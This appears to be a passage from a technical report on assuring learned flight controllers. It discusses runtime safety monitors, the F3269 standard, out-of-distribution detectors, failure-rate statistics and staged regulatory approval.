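Engineers with no evidence about the learned controller could assume that it gives an unsafe command on every flight. The monitor's miss rate and the back-up's failure rate would then have to meet the safety target alone, and in the example they add up to about 10⁻³ per flight. Engineers could instead test all three parts together in the storm. To keep the risk from storms below 10⁻⁷ per flight, they would have to show that the combined system fails in at most one storm in 1,000. About 3,000 simulated storms without a failure would show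 this, if the simulator accurately models how a storm affects the sensors and the back-up.

### Evidence from working monitors

Cofer describes a Collins demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. When the intruder came too close, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed an avoidance path. The assurance software predicted where both aircraft would go, checked the separation, and chose which plan to fly. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, which tested the switch directly. Cofer does not give the rates of missed or unnecessary switches, and neither term of the risk bound can be calculated without them.

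*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a detection rate for simulated cars. A learned policy chose the lane and speed, the researchers introduced random faults, and a monitor checked each command against the mission. In 36 runs, the monitor detected 89 percent of the faults, plus or minus 10 points, and mission success rose from 28 to 75 percent. The trial did not measure how often the monitor intervened unnecessarily. In flight research, Feldman and colleagues come closest to reporting both rates, but their monitor warns a test pilot instead of switching controllers.

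The monitor's own software also has to work. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, distinguish two requirements. The monitor must check the property that engineers intended, and the program on the aircraft must do what the monitor's description specifies. Their tool proves the second for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses on experimental vehicles. It found several errors in the software that translates Copilot into C, including a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. Such a proof does not show whether 120 metres was the right height at which to switch.

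### The industry standard and its critics

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement. The 2017 edition covers unmanned aircraft with a "complex function" that engineers cannot assure by conventional means. A safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function surround it, and all three must meet conventional standards. In an example in the appendix, the complex function is a human pilot and the monitor prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. The US Air Force's F-16s have such a system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up if the pilot does not act in time. The 2021 revision, F3269-21, extended the standard to aircraft systems in general.

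Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on work by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021. They note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 standard as an acceptable means of compliance, and they doubt that the approach works for every function. One of their examples is a taxiing aircraft that uses a network to follow the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if the network's output conflicts with that of a conventional vision program, or if the images look unfamiliar. Stopping is simple, but it may be dangerous on an active runway and is impossible in the air.

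Recognising danger may also be as difficult as the original task. A monitor that checks whether a network has overlooked another aircraft must be able to find that aircraft itself. Cima and colleagues argue that when a monitor is this complicated, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by improving the main function. They would assign a high assurance level to the network and its monitor together. They would also limit the network to the smallest task that needs learning, so that conventional software could handle the rest, rather than having one network turn camera images directly into elevator commands.

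### Keeping the controller inside tested conditions

Manufacturers can also declare a narrower ODD and switch the learned controller off outside it. This is straightforward when the aircraft can measure the relevant condition, as with a crosswind limit of 15 knots. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, plan to write a machine-readable description of the ODD that can be used both to generate test scenarios near the ODD's edges and to monitor the aircraft in flight. Using one description for both would prevent the monitor from allowing conditions the tests left out.

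Other departures from the ODD are harder to measure. A camera image may contain an unfamiliar kind of glare, or every sensor value may be normal while their combination is new. Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm above a threshold. Engineers can calculate the score in several ways:

- They can measure the distance to the nearest training examples.
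- They can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.
- They can run several networks and measure how much they disagree.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes monitors that predict performance from the activity inside a controller's network. Engineers fit these monitors to simulated data before flight, so an error in the simulator can affect the monitors as well as the controller.

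A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm when there is no danger, as it might for a new paint scheme on a runway that doesn't affect the landing. It can also miss danger, either because the network handles a familiar input badly or because the detector discards the detail that matters. Image detectors usually compress each image to a few numbers first, because they work poorly with hundreds of thousands. Cima and colleagues point out that an abnormal image can still produce normal numbers, although abnormal numbers do mean that the image is abnormal.

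Engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary flights, which are plentiful. Measuring its miss rate requires examples of dangerous conditions, and engineers need the detector because those examples are scarce. If it catches all 30 microbursts in the archive, its miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent microbursts. Engineers can test it on artificial examples, but an autoencoder that recognises simulated ice may miss a form that nobody has simulated. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the detector as a safety monitor that needs much the same statistical analysis as the main function.

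When a condition is rare, most alarms for it are also false. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of microbursts and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other flights. If one flight in 100,000 meets a microburst, a million flights will produce about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. A crew that sees a thousand false alarms for every true one will learn to ignore the alarms. If the alarm switches controllers automatically, the back-up will fly almost entirely in harmless conditions, so it needs to be very safe there too.

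An alarm helps only if there is time to respond. A drone that detects strong gusts before takeoff can stay on the ground, but an airliner that detects them 50 feet above the runway is already outside the ODD. It must land or climb away in conditions the learned controller isn't approved for.

### Approval in stages

A regulator can first approve a learned controller where a failure would do little harm, then widen the approval as evidence accumulates. At first, the learned controller might only calculate commands while a conventional controller flies the aircraft. This exposes it to real sensors but, like replay, doesn't show how the aircraft would respond to its commands. It might then fly cargo over empty land in good weather, and later fly at night, in stronger winds or over towns.

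The amount of evidence from each stage depends on the size of the fleet. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year. For the smaller fleets below, each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year:

| Fleet | Hours in a year | Bound after a year without failure (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a failure in a year if the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
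| 10 aircraft | 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 0.3% |
| 100 aircraft | 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3% |
| 1,000 aircraft | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 26% |
| All jet transports | 75 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 99.9% |

The maximum permitted rate of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the actual rate were 100 times higher, a fleet of 100 aircraft would probably fly for decades before a failure revealed it. All the world's jets together would have to fly for 40 years without a failure to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. Jets collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, which is roughly once every nine years for the whole world fleet. Counting collisions therefore could not show within a reasonable time whether a new avoidance system was better than the old one.

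In-service monitoring is more useful for events that come before accidents. If the monitor overrides the learned controller once in every 10,000 flight hours, 100 aircraft will log about 30 switches in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent and to notice if it triples after a software update. With two-hour flights, the same fleet will meet about 15 of the storms in the earlier example. Engineers can use these encounters to check the assumed storm frequency and the simulator. But even if the controller gets through all 15 without a failure, its failure rate in such storms could still be 18 percent.

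The log will not directly show unsafe commands that the monitor missed but that happened to cause no harm. Engineers can look for these commands by keeping the raw sensor data and running a slower, more thorough check on the ground. They also have to record how often the aircraft left the ODD and what the crew did. Each extension of the approval, for example from light winds to storms, needs its own tests before passengers depend on it.

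### When the back-up is worse

Supporters argue that these restrictions let regulators approve useful systems before there is a way to measure tail risk. Cofer proposes starting with networks whose failure has minor effects, and networks with few inputs and a simple ODD. He thinks the networks in the second group could eventually qualify for the highest assurance level, because engineers can prove that they have no unwanted behaviour or test their inputs very densely. He expects vision networks in critical roles to remain difficult.

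The argument is strongest when the back-up is reliable and the aircraft can safely do without the learned controller's benefit. For example, if the monitor switches off a network that chooses more economical paths during a storm, the aircraft burns some extra fuel. The argument is much weaker for a controller trained to recover from emergencies, because the monitor may switch it off in the conditions it was built for.

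In the landing example, the learned controller fails in one severe-shear landing out of 100, which contributes 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability per landing. Suppose the back-up fails in one such landing out of ten. Adding a monitor that switches to the back-up whenever it detects severe shear would then raise the contribution to 10⁻⁵. If the monitor could instead switch only in the severe-shear landings where the learned controller would have failed, and the back-up still saved nine out of ten of those, the contribution would fall to 10⁻⁷.

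The safety benefit therefore depends on whether the monitor detects dangerous weather or an imminent controller failure, which is much harder to detect. The landings that the learned controller fails to handle are also likely to be the most violent, so the back-up may save fewer than nine in ten of them. To choose a switching rule, engineers would have to fly both controllers through the same simulated shear thousands of times, in a simulator they can trust near the stall.
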